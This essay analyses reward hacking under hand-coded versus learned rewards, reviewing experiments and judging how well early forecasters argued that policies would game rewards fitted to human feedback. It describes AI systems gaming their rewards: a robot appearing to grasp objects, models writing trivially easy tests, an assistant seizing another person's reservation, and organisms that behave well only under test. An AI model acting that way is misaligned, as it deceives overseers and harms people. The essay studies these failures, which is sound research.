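The Atari results still gave researchers a reason for optimism. Ibarz and colleagues "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen". In online runs, they also saw the predicted reward rise while the game score fell, especially when the labels contained errors, but the score then recovered. Their explanation is that once an exploit becomes common in the policy's play, it starts to appear in the clips sent to the labeller. The labeller marks it down, the reward model changes, and the exploit stops earning reward.

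The claim holds for exploits of errors in the reward model. It does not cover the dropped ball in Pong and Breakout, which the paper treats as a mismatch between the labellers' goal and the score. With online labels, the agent was still rewarded for dropping the ball, and if the intended goal was to win the game, that behaviour was also reward hacking.

Another difficulty with the frozen test is that it changed two things at once. The new policy received no fresh labels, and it had to learn from scratch with a reward model trained alongside a different policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the second change in a simulated running robot, using synthetic labels. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling. With more training between rounds, the first policy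 did better, but new policies trained on its frozen reward model did worse. They suspect that the labels had become concentrated on good running, which left the reward model with little information about the clumsy movements of an untrained policy.

If the same thing happened in the Atari games, online feedback corrected the reward model in the situations the policy reached and left errors elsewhere. McKinney and colleagues caution that the cause in Atari may be different. But their result shows that a policy can behave well even if its reward model does not describe the task accurately. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to train another policy on the reward model, though it hardly matters to someone who wants only the original policy.

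Later evidence on how long a repair lasts is mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, blood glucose control and a pandemic. New policies trained on the corrected rewards performed nearly optimally in all three, but performance on the glucose task got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On learning to summarize* describes a less successful attempt with a model that wrote music. The commenter let the policy drift far from its starting model and labelled the bad pieces it found, but the policy then produced slightly different bad pieces. This is one person's recollection, without data, but it is what one would expect if a reward model has more errors than anyone has time to label.

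In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) set out a research programme built on learned rewards and called the gaming of those rewards "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach. They thought better reward models could solve the problem in principle, and noted that researchers had avoided it in practice in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. They left open whether it could also be avoided in harder tasks.

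The results from 2017 to 2019 supported only limited conclusions. Policies could exploit learned rewards even when every label was correct, and in small settings fresh labels removed most of the exploits that researchers noticed. However, the labeller in most of those runs was a program with access to the true score, so exploits could not fool it and every new label moved the reward model closer to that score. In the cases of the grasping hand and the copied summaries, people had to recognise the failure themselves, and the researchers had to intervene.

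## What differs between a written rule and a fitted model of human judgment

A hand-coded reward usually goes wrong because its author left out a condition. A learned reward can go wrong even if everyone involved knows what they want. The labellers may not see what matters, they may choose badly, or the reward model may generalise badly from good choices. In an invented boat race, simpler than CoastRunners, these different errors can teach the boat the same behaviour.

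### One race with two kinds of reward

Suppose a race gives 1 point for each target the boat hits. In 100 steps, a boat that finishes the course hits 20 targets, and a boat that circles a cluster of reappearing targets hits 30. The designers want the boat to finish, but circling earns 10 more points because the written rule gives no points for finishing.

Now suppose a reward model learns from people who compare clips of the race. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in score that the fit will assign to two kinds of clip:

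gap = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the share of comparisons in which labellers prefer the first kind, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result depends on what the clips show.

If the clips are long enough to show the circling, labellers might prefer progress 90 per cent of the time. The learned reward is then higher for progress than for circling by ln 9, or about 2.2. It ranks the two behaviours correctly, which the written rule did not, and the 10 per cent of bad choices only make the gap smaller.

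If the clips are too short to reveal the loop, each one just shows a boat hitting targets. Labellers might then prefer the clip with more hits 60 per cent of the time, which gives a gap in fitted reward of ln 1.5, or about 0.4, in favour of circling. Another thousand labels on clips of the same length would only make that estimate more precise.

In the last version, nobody labels a circling boat. When labellers compare boats that stay on the course, they choose the clip with one extra hit 55 per cent of the time, perhaps because hits tend to go with progress. Each hit is then worth ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reward model adds up hits, the circling boat's 10 extra hits earn it 2 points more than finishing would. That difference amounts to a prediction that people would prefer the circling boat 88 per cent of the time.

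In both of the last two versions, training would favour circling, as it would under the written rule. You could not tell from the boat's behaviour which error had caused it, but each error needs a different fix. The programmer has to reward progress, while the people collecting labels need longer clips in one case and some clips of circling boats in the other.

### Where the error comes from

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a Berkeley researcher then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes three ways a learned reward can go wrong. The first is mistaken feedback. In her example, a user asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation, and the user, who sees only the reservation, approves. The second is a feature that never appears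 in training, such as lava that a robot encounters only later. The third is a feature that people like in small amounts. If they like answers with a few emojis, the reward model may give emojis a constant positive weight, and the policy then puts them everywhere.

Of the errors in learned rewards, only mistaken feedback requires a human judge. A condition omitted from a written rule can be the same error as a gap in the labels. A programmer who never thinks of lava will leave it out of the rule, and one who adds a point per emoji has not considered responses with large numbers of them.

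Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a very close match of this kind in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*). Nearly all the examples approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth rather than a lower absolute distance. They computed the labels from a hand-coded true reward and used 52,326 distinct comparisons, so neither careless labellers nor a small dataset can explain the result.

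If positions in front of the mouth count as positive, the signed and absolute distances are the same until the spoon reaches the mouth. At 10 cm past it, the signed distance is −10 cm and falling, while the absolute distance is 10 cm and rising. The learned reward therefore encouraged the robot to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The robot succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for one trained on the true reward. A programmer who forgot to take the absolute value would have written much the same reward.

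### Finding the error in advance

If a programmer had made that mistake, a colleague could have found it by reading one line of code. A reward model has no such line, so developers usually test it on comparisons left out of its training data, and this test can miss the problem completely.

In another task studied by Tien and colleagues, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model matched 96.6 per cent of the held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast. It reached the target in 10 per cent of attempts, against 83 per cent with the true reward. The spinning policy averaged 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one only 3.4, so the training algorithm had succeeded in finding a policy that the learned reward scored highly. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training comparisons, and presumably included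 little or no fast spinning. Some reward models with more than 99 per cent accuracy also produced poor policies.

The researchers could still diagnose the fault afterwards by measuring how the score changed with each input. The score rose with the speed of a joint and with the distance from the target along one axis. An error in a learned reward can therefore be found, but it helps to have a bad policy's behavior as a clue to where to look.

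Reading a written rule is not always enough either, as the boat in CoastRunners showed. *RLNVR* (2025) gives another example, a reward for a language model that included separate penalties for echoing the prompt, repetition, lack of variety and other faults. Each penalty was between 0.1 and 0.3, while good outputs typically earned 0.1 to 0.8. But several penalties could apply at once and cancel out whatever a more creative answer earned, and the model learned to echo its prompt despite the penalty for doing so. The designers could see all the numbers but had not worked out how they would add up on the outputs that the model produced during training.

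### Rewriting a rule and adding labels

An edit to a written rule applies everywhere. If the invented race rewarded only new progress along the course, circling would earn nothing anywhere. New labels mainly correct the reward model near the labelled examples, so labelling a few clips of a boat circling one cluster of targets may not correct the reward for circling the next. However, a labeller can reject the circling boat without being able to define progress, whereas the programmer has to write a formula for it.

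Rewriting a rule can also fail. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used written rewards to train a model on questions about space. One reward checked that the model put its observations between a pair of tags before answering, but some outputs passed with nothing between the tags. After the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs contained extra pairs of tags, which made the text longer without adding any thought. The successful repair in *RLNVR* changed only the size of the penalties, cutting them by 60 to 75 per cent.

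Some repairs to learned rewards look more like rewriting a rule. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, and the resulting policies did much better. They added no labels, but they decided which facts the reward model could use. Dragan proposes that a system should keep track of its uncertainty about the reward, so that when people approve of a few emojis, it remains uncertain whether many would be good. She adds that this would not help if the feedback were systematically biased.

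Both kinds of repair depend on somebody noticing the problem. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice as "patching", in which developers see bad behaviour and change the reward to stop encouraging it. They point out that this works only if the overseer can detect the behaviour, whatever the source of the reward. Someone watching the spinning arm can see that it has failed, but the user with the stolen reservation can't tell that anything is wrong and would presumably go on approving. A written rule that checked only whether the user's name was in the booking system would also miss the problem.

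### Skilled play and nonsense text

The best-known exploits of written rewards look skilful, while those of language reward models are closer to gibberish. The boat had to time its circles. In the traffic simulation used by Laidlaw and colleagues, autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. For language models, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes nonsensical text as a possible result of training against an imperfect reward model.

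Some people in online AI safety forums find this contrast reassuring. They say that if developers remove the KL penalty and optimise hard against a language reward model, the policy just prints one word over and over, which earns a high reward but shows no dangerous competence. They find the ingenuity of reinforcement learning agents like the boat more worrying.

The claim fairly describes what often happens without a penalty. For example, Ziegler and colleagues got repetitions of the word "easily" when they used a sentiment classifier as the reward. But this does not establish that learned rewards produce harmless exploits in general.

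A policy trained with a limit on its KL divergence from the starting model can find exploits that are simple but not gibberish. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes an agent that started from the language model Mixtral and played a teacher in a conversation. The agent found that its reward model gave a high score if both sides stayed silent. The researchers had limited its total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats over the whole episode. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and 10 nats are enough for a policy to produce every time a conversation that the starting model would produce about once in 22,000 attempts. Most of the divergence came at the beginning. Once the silence was established, continuing it added little, presumably because the starting model also gave continued silence a high probability.

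Written rewards can also produce degenerate text, such as the empty tags and echoed prompts, and learned rewards can produce purposeful movement when the policy controls a robot. The table sorts some of these examples by type of reward and setting.

| | Game or simulator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded reward | A boat circles for points; cars block on-ramps | Empty tags; echoed prompts |
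| Learned reward | An arm spins; a robot moves a spoon past the mouth; a paddle prolongs a volley in Pong | One word repeated; copied summaries; mutual silence |

The table has only a few illustrative cases, so it can't show how common each kind of exploit is. Among these cases, exploits in the same column resemble one another at least as much as exploits in the same row. The form of an exploit seems to depend heavily on what the policy can do. For example, if a system can only write text, any exploit it finds will consist of text.

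Developers are also more likely to catch nonsense than a plausible wrong answer, so the gibberish cases are weak evidence about the rest.

### What else changed between the boat and the chatbot

Comparing a game agent from 2016 with a chatbot from 2022 cannot isolate the effect of the reward's source, because the two systems also differ in other ways. The game agent, which steered a boat, had to learn how to play from its reward. The chatbot started as a language model that could already write and had often been trained to imitate good answers. Much of its sensible behaviour therefore predated the reward's influence, and developers added a KL penalty to preserve it.

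The invented race shows how much such a penalty can matter. Suppose the policy makes a single choice in each race, to finish or to circle, and the starting policy circles in 1 race out of 100. Under the penalised reward, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of circling by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With the written rule's gap of 10 points, the policy circles in 99.6 per cent of races when β is 1 but in fewer than 3 per cent when β is 10, although the rule is equally flawed in both cases. With the learned gap of 0.4, the policy circles in 37 per cent of races when β is 0.1 and in 1.5 per cent when β is 1. Someone comparing an unpenalised written reward with a penalised learned one could easily credit the learned reward with the effect of the penalty.

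Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind with hand-coded proxy rewards in simulations and learned ones in RLHF. Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380 in traffic control and from 16.4 to 9.2 in RLHF. With a KL penalty on the policy's choice of actions, the kind used in RLHF, the true rewards were −1,330 and 16.8, both slightly better than the base policy's. The penalty therefore prevented the policy from exploiting either a written rule or a learned reward. However, the researchers chose the best penalty weight they tried using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

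Other experiments found less benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), adding the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the paper warns that this may depend on the training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a policy against an AI judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policy hacked its reward in much the same way at every weight. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* found that training with written rewards easily collapsed without a penalty, but that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. The penalty's effect clearly varies, but not according to whether the reward is written or learned.

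The length of an episode also changed. The boat made a long series of decisions, and turning back towards the lagoon led to reward only through the targets it would hit later. In RLHF, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues call this "essentially a contextual bandit problem", meaning that the policy makes one choice and receives one score, and its choice does not affect any later situation.

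In longer tasks, small changes in behaviour can build up. A glucose controller that gave slightly less insulin than its base policy at each step chose almost the same individual actions, but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with a KL penalty on actions failed to improve on the base policy. Penalising differences from the base policy in how often each combination of situation and action occurred worked much better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single answers, so a safeguard that works for a chatbot may fail when the same model takes many steps.

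Farquhar and colleagues separate exploits that need only one action from those that need several. They had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code, with a reward for the code that depended on the model's own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct tests that were so easy almost any code could pass them. They then trained each step only on its own reward, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later. The model stopped writing trivial tests, and its code did better on a separate set of high-quality ones. This method removes the incentive to prepare an exploit in advance, but it does not prevent exploits that fit into a single answer, such as telling users what they already believe. A chatbot that answers only once may therefore avoid exploits that need several steps.

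A fair test would change the reward's source and keep everything else the same. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed such a comparison as a thought experiment in 2024, The Decoder reports. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go from wins and losses, and Karpathy imagined training it instead on about 100,000 human comparisons of board positions. He called the resulting reward a "vibe check" and argued that RLHF cannot run for long before a model learns to game the reward.

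Real experiments come close to this design. Tien and colleagues trained policies for the same robot and task on the true reward and on a learned one, and Christiano and colleagues did the same earlier with Atari games. These comparisons show that fitting a reward can introduce errors that were not in the original. However, the written reward in each case was correct by definition, because the researchers also used it to score the results. So these experiments don't show whether a learned reward is worse than the flawed rule a programmer would have written for a task with no known score.

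### Rewards that combine rules and judgments

Many rewards for language models are partly written and partly learned. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes several. For DeepMind's Sparrow, researchers wrote rules of behaviour, human raters marked violations, and a reward model learned to predict those marks. Anthropic's Constitutional AI used written principles to guide an AI system's preference judgments. OpenAI broke its safety rules into simple statements about an answer and fitted a formula that combined them into a reward. In each case, people wrote down part of the goal, and a fitted model determined how the words applied to a particular answer.

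AUTORULE derives written rules from preferences. A language model receives pairs of answers, with a label showing which is better, and explains why. It then extracts general rules from its explanations and merges duplicates. During training, another language model gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether each answer satisfies each rule. The share of rules satisfied is added to the usual reward, which consists of a reward model's score and a KL penalty.

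Wang and Xiong trained policies for two passes over the data. After 52 steps, the win rates of two baselines began to fall, while those of AUTORULE and a baseline tuned to control length remained high. On a second set of questions, AUTORULE ended about 5 percentage points ahead of all the baselines. Each evaluation used only 128 examples, so these differences are uncertain. Wang and Xiong suggest that yes-or-no checks are harder to exploit than a reward model's finer scores.

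The experiment does not show that extracting rules was enough to produce this benefit, because part of the improvement may have come from a condition that Wang and Xiong wrote by hand. They told the checking model to accept an answer only if it was concise, and they also rescaled the rule-based reward. In a separate comparison with GPT-4 that corrected for length, the full method won 21.6 per cent of the time. Without the conciseness instruction and the rescaling, it won 14.5 per cent, less than the best baseline's 16.8.

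The rules were also less fixed than rules written in code, which give the same result for the same input. The effect of "be concise" depends on how the checking model interprets it. When Wang and Xiong repeated the same checks 100 times with some randomness in the model's output, the model gave its more common answer about 83 per cent of the time on average. They turned this randomness off during training. An exploit might use a loophole in the rule's wording, an error in the model's interpretation, or a bad pattern in the preferences from which the rule came. Rewriting the rule would directly address only the first.

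### Sorting exploits by what they target

A reward often has no single source, so it can be more useful to ask which part of the system an exploit targets. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes four classes. A policy can exploit a surface feature that tends to go with good work, such as length. It can take a shortcut in its reasoning that the final answer does not reveal, which the survey calls exploitation at the level of representation. It can exploit weaknesses of the evaluator, for instance with text designed to influence an AI judge. Or it can change the environment used for the evaluation, by rewriting tests or altering logs.

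According to the survey, surface features are likely to be a problem mainly with human and AI preferences, and hidden shortcuts with programmed graders, which often check the answer and ignore how the model reached it. But the survey also argues that the basic instability arises whatever the source of the reward, because every reward reduces a complicated goal to a simpler score, so some good and bad behaviours will receive the same number.

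The cases described earlier support the view that these classes do not depend on whether the reward was written by hand or learned from human judgments. The extra tags exploited length, a surface feature, under a written rule. GenProg changed the environment of a hand-coded test by deleting the files with the correct answers. The survey also lists camera-angle tricks under the environment. That would put the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object in the same class as GenProg, even though its reward came from human judgments.

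Wang and colleagues also claim that exploits escalate from surface features to the environment as policies become more capable. Early cases give some reason to doubt that exploits must follow this order. GenProg reached the answer files through random edits and selection, without any understanding of the test. A more capable policy may be able to find such exploits more often and in more complicated systems, but a weak one can also find them when they are easy enough to reach.

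## What forecasters from 2014 to 2020 inferred, and whether they were entitled to

Researchers who warned that future AI systems would game their rewards often illustrated the warning with the boat, the flipped brick and similar cases. A sceptic could object to the warning as follows:

1. The recorded cases of reward gaming mostly involved hand-coded rewards.
2. Forecasters used those cases to predict that policies would game learned rewards too.
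3. Hand-coded and learned rewards differ in ways that affect how they fail.
4. Forecasters gave no separate argument about learned rewards.

It would follow that the prediction was unjustified, even if it later came true.

This charge is a reconstruction. Critics of AI risk arguments have made related complaints, but none of the critics discussed below puts it in this form. Its claim about the recorded cases is correct, since 47 of the 60 early entries in DeepMind's list involved hand-coded rewards. The two kinds of reward also differ in where errors come from and how people can find them. But the charge is fair only against forecasters who extended the warning to learned rewards by analogy alone, not against those who discussed only hand-coded rewards or who gave some argument or evidence about learned ones.

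### The boat as a case for human feedback

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine that meets the terms of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of "the programmers who defined the goal". In one of his examples, a machine whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The passage concerns goals that somebody has put into words. It is a thought experiment about a machine far more intelligent than people, so it does not depend on any recorded case of gaming, such as the boat example from two years later.

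Bostrom discussed machines that learn their values in a different part of the book. There he also made the broader claim that reinforcement learning has "an inherent tendency to produce the wireheading failure mode" as the system becomes more intelligent. Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the things that are supposed to earn it. This claim would cover both hand-coded and learned rewards, because it concerns the signal rather than the rule or model that computes it.

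The computer scientist Stuart Russell also directed his main criticism at written goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compared designers who give a machine a fixed objective to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn more from their behaviour. He discussed at length how people's behaviour can misrepresent their preferences, and he warned that a machine might gain from controlling the person who hands out its rewards, but he still treated the failures of written objectives as a reason to try learned ones.

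In OpenAI's post about the boat, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei drew the same lesson, that designers often find it hard or impossible to specify exactly what they want and so use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. They suggested three remedies. A system could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge its behaviour during training. Or the system could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, which would probably favour finishing, since most racing games have that aim.

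Each of these remedies takes the goal from human behaviour, human judgment or other games, and none relies on the score that caused the boat's failure. Clark and Amodei would be unlikely to recommend them if they thought the boat had shown that learned rewards would fail. They treated the boat as a reason to use human feedback, so the charge gets their inference backwards.

### Why a policy might game a fitted reward

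A forecaster needs two claims to predict that a policy will game a learned reward. The first is that training can find high-scoring behaviour that the designers did not foresee. The early cases support this well, and it matters little who wrote the reward, because the claim is about the power of the search. The second is that the learned reward will give high scores to some bad behaviour. The boat case cannot support this claim, because a person watching the boat would have rated its behaviour poorly.

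Support for the second claim came from image recognition. Researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) applied this finding to rewards in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argued that sophisticated rewards will have to refer to abstract concepts, that neural networks may have to learn those concepts, and that these networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. A policy might then exploit a learned reward that has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension" of its input.

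Clark and Amodei made the same point later that year in OpenAI's post. They wrote that if neural networks extrapolate a reward, the result could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. They were discussing the reward inferred from many games and did not mention human feedback by name. But a reward model in RLHF is also a neural network that extrapolates from limited data, namely a limited number of human choices, so the warning applies to it.

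They also gave a plainer example. In many racing games, a player who drives off the road loses only a few points. A system that learned its reward from such games might assign only a small penalty to leaving the road in a new setting where the stakes are much higher. This failure comes from applying a reward that was correct for the games to a setting where it is wrong, and it involves no strange input.

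Even rare errors in a reward model could matter. Suppose a reward model badly overrates 1 in every 10,000 behaviours. A random check of 1,000 behaviours would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. A policy that tried a million behaviours at random would try about 100 of the overrated ones, and training would then make them more likely because they score so well. Amodei and colleagues describe this as an "adversarial relationship" between the learning system and its reward function.

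In 2016 no one had yet tested this argument directly. Many attacks on image classifiers use the network's internal calculations to choose which pixels to change, whereas a policy usually receives only a score for its behaviour. Even if the reward model overrated some behaviour, training might not reach it. Leike and colleagues later added that an attacker can feed a classifier any image, but a robot can only influence its reward model's inputs by moving around in its environment. Some of the inputs that would fool the reward model may therefore be impossible for the robot to produce.

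That qualification is much weaker for a language model, because the policy itself writes the text that the reward model scores. The argument from adversarial examples therefore applies more directly to chatbots than to the robots and game-playing agents that were the main examples in 2016.

By 2018, forecasters had evidence from experiments with learned rewards. Leike and colleagues cited the boat and the stories from digital evolution to explain reward gaming, but their concrete example was the Atari experiment in which a frozen reward model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed. They also reported the experiments in which researchers had avoided the problem. They were proposing a programme built on learned rewards, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of those rewards.

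They also stated the programme's assumptions, the first of which was that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." To support the ambition, they gave a short proof that a suitable reward exists. They considered the set of all complete records of behaviour that the user would accept, and defined a reward that the agent receives only while its record belongs to that set. If the set is not empty, the best policy under this reward behaves acceptably. They acknowledged that this does not show that a reward model could represent such a function, or learn it from a realistic number of labels.

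*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had anticipated the trouble with frozen reward models. One defence it considered was to fit the reward in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent could not influence it. Amodei and colleagues warned that this would give up the ability to keep learning the reward, "which may create other vulnerabilities". They also suggested a second system to search for situations that the first system rated highly but a person would rate poorly. Online feedback in the Atari games later did something similar more simply.

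### People as part of the reward

A separate argument concerned the people who supply the judgments. Amodei and colleagues observed that every reward must be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a chip, and that a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with that process. When a person is part of the process, the agent has an "incentive to coerce or harm them".

They also gave milder examples, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If it earns reward when there are no messes, it might cover a mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time for such an inspection for every training example, so designers might use a quicker signal, such as whether the user seems happy when they first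 see the office. A robot trained on this signal alone could sweep the mess under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues hoped that occasional careful evaluations would discourage such tricks. Hiding the mess would make the user's first reaction a poor guide to the careful evaluation that counted, so the robot would learn not to hide it. This works only if the careful evaluation reliably finds the hidden mess; otherwise, the robot still benefits from hiding it.

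The 2017 case of the hand that only appeared to grasp its object fits this argument closely, because the policy benefited from what the evaluator could not see. Forecasters could have predicted this kind of failure without the boat or any other example of a hand-coded reward, although the 2016 paper did not predict that particular trick.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 experiments with learned rewards, made a broader argument in a 2019 post called "What failure looks like". In its first part, "You get what you measure", he argued that machine learning will help most with goals that are easy to measure, and that these will diverge from what people care about. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. For a while, people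 would notice the problems and improve the measures, but eventually the systems could become too complicated for people to keep up with.

This argument does not depend on the video game cases, and it covers human judgment directly, because a person's reported satisfaction is one of the measures that can diverge from their interests. Its weakness is that Christiano was reasoning about how whole societies would use AI, which the small experiments available in 2019 could hardly test.

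Krakovna and colleagues also treated rewards learned from human feedback separately, after discussing the boat and the brick. They gave two reasons why such rewards could be wrong. The feedback could be misleading, for which they cited the grasping hand, or the learned reward could generalise poorly. They then went beyond their evidence and suggested that a system that directs traffic might nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Users would be satisfied, but only because the system had changed what they wanted. They reasoned that any specification, including "preferences stored in the head of a human", exists in some physical form that a system acting in the real world may be able to alter.

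### How the texts compare

The table gives the grade for each of the seven texts, with the words or evidence that decide it.

| Text | Basis for the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014), on perverse instantiation | "the programmers who defined the goal" | Written goals only |
| Amodei and colleagues | "pathologically high values"; adversarial examples; people as part of the reward process | Own argument about learned rewards |
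| OpenAI, on the boat | "unnatural" regions of high reward in neural networks | Own argument, stated briefly |
| Leike and colleagues | The frozen reward models in Atari games | Own argument and direct evidence |
| Christiano (2019) | "You get what you measure" | Own argument, independent of the game cases |
| Russell (2019) | Mainly fixed objectives, but also the difficulty of learning from people | Own argument about learning from people |
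| Krakovna and colleagues | The grasping hand; poor generalisation | Own argument and one experiment |

Six of the seven forecasters gave a separate argument. Bostrom gave none in his passage on perverse instantiation, but he didn't rely on the recorded cases there or make any prediction about learned rewards.

A forecast can have a separate argument and still be weak. OpenAI's warning takes up one sentence, and Krakovna and colleagues had a single experiment in which a policy misled a labeller. But most of these forecasters claimed no more than their evidence supported. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a learned reward "may be vulnerable", and Leike and colleagues said that one of the biggest open questions was whether people could overcome reward gaming in practice. They were entitled to say that policies could game learned rewards, but not to estimate how often it would happen or to claim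 that learned rewards would be as easy to game as written ones.

### Claims that did rest on analogy

Some claims in the seven texts depend on analogy, though none of the texts depends on it throughout. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the spread of reward hacking across so many domains "suggests that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem". In one of their examples, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Cases like this show that the problem is general among tasks with written criteria, but no number of them can show that it extends to criteria learned from people.

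The paper also gives a better reason for expecting the problem to be general. It considers the view that the individual cases have little in common, so that each designer simply needs to choose a better objective. Against this, Amodei and colleagues list six causes that could operate in many systems:

- the agent can only observe the goal imperfectly;
- complicated systems contain bugs;
- neural networks learn abstract concepts with errors;
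- a measure that normally tracks success stops doing so under strong optimisation, an effect known as Goodhart's law;
- an objective can reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular;
- the agent can tamper with the process that computes its reward.

None of these causes requires a person to have written the reward, and the one about abstract concepts applies only to learned models. The later failures of learned rewards match several of the others. The grasping hand was a case of incomplete observation, and the reversed sign in OpenAI's language experiments was a bug. The self-reinforcing objective also has a counterpart. As Stephen Casper and colleagues explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy produces more of whatever its reward model overrates and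 less of what it underrates. Labellers then see fewer of the alternatives that could correct the error. An inference from the boat to a reward model is much stronger if it relies on a cause they share than if it relies on the number of cases.

Krakovna and colleagues closed by saying that specification gaming was "far from solved" despite proposals such as reward modelling, and that the number of examples in their list demonstrated the magnitude of the problem. But most of the examples involved hand-coded rewards or simulator bugs, so the list could not show how large the problem was for reward models.

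Their inference from the simulator bugs was better supported. They acknowledged that such bugs might seem irrelevant to the real world, where there is no simulator to exploit, but argued that the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption. The designers of a real traffic system, for example, might assume that its software has no security holes. They were openly drawing an analogy, but they identified what the two cases have in common.

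Their forecast that the problem would grow as AI systems improve is harder to assess. The argument is that a strong learning algorithm can find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a weaker one would miss it and stay closer to the intended behaviour. That should apply to any fixed reward. But a more capable system may also make a learned reward more accurate, as Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018. They reasoned that an agent that is good at many real tasks may already have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and that people might need far less feedback to point it towards these concepts than to teach them from scratch. They also noted that a more competent agent may be better at avoiding unsafe situations. Forecasters therefore had reasons to expect that the problem could either grow or shrink with learned rewards, and no measurements to show which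 effect would be larger.

### The early cases in later work on RLHF

Writers on RLHF kept citing the early cases after 2020. Casper and colleagues say that reward hacking "has been observed in AI systems, including those trained with RLHF", and cite DeepMind's post on specification gaming and the theoretical paper that defined unhackable rewards. The same paragraph also cites direct evidence from language models that produced nonsense when researchers trained them without a KL penalty. The first two sources would be thin support on their own, because the post has one example with human feedback and the theoretical paper shows what is possible without reporting any trained system.

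The survey also gives arguments that could not have come from the early cases. One is that comparisons record which option a labeller prefers but not by how much. Suppose option A is worth 1, and labellers always recognise this. Option B is worth 10, but they notice this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise rate it worthless. They will prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to these choices will score A higher, by about 0.4 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Yet even if B really were worthless whenever labellers rated it so, its average value would be 4, against 1 for A. A programmer who wrote down the average values would score B higher.

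Casper and colleagues also state that RLHF "can mitigate reward hacking relative to hand-specified proxies", so they do not treat the two kinds of reward as interchangeable. However, they apply one result about hand-written rewards to learned rewards without comment. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which the researchers wrote the flawed rewards themselves, as showing that reward hacking becomes more likely as an agent's raw capabilities increase.

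Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the same experiments to argue that specifying rewards correctly gets harder as policies become more capable. Their paper is about systems trained with RLHF, so the charge has some force here. The experiments are good evidence about hand-coded proxies, but whether the trend holds for a reward model that may improve along with the policy is a separate empirical question.

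Elsewhere, Ngo and colleagues clearly distinguish the two kinds of reward. They write that many agents trained on "hard-coded reward functions" learn to exploit them, sometimes through bugs in the training environment. They add that rewards learned from human feedback help to avoid the most obvious mistakes but can still lead to reward hacking in simple settings. Their examples are the grasping hand and language models whose summaries the reward model scored highly but people rated poorly.

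When they discuss policies that behave well only under observation, they return to the older kind of case. They describe as a "precursor" digital organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were testing them. The organisms stopped the unwanted behaviour during the test and resumed it afterwards. This response evolved without human feedback or any understanding by the organisms. The case shows that selecting against a behaviour can produce a way of passing the test instead of eliminating the behaviour, but it doesn't show how readily a language model would learn to do the same.

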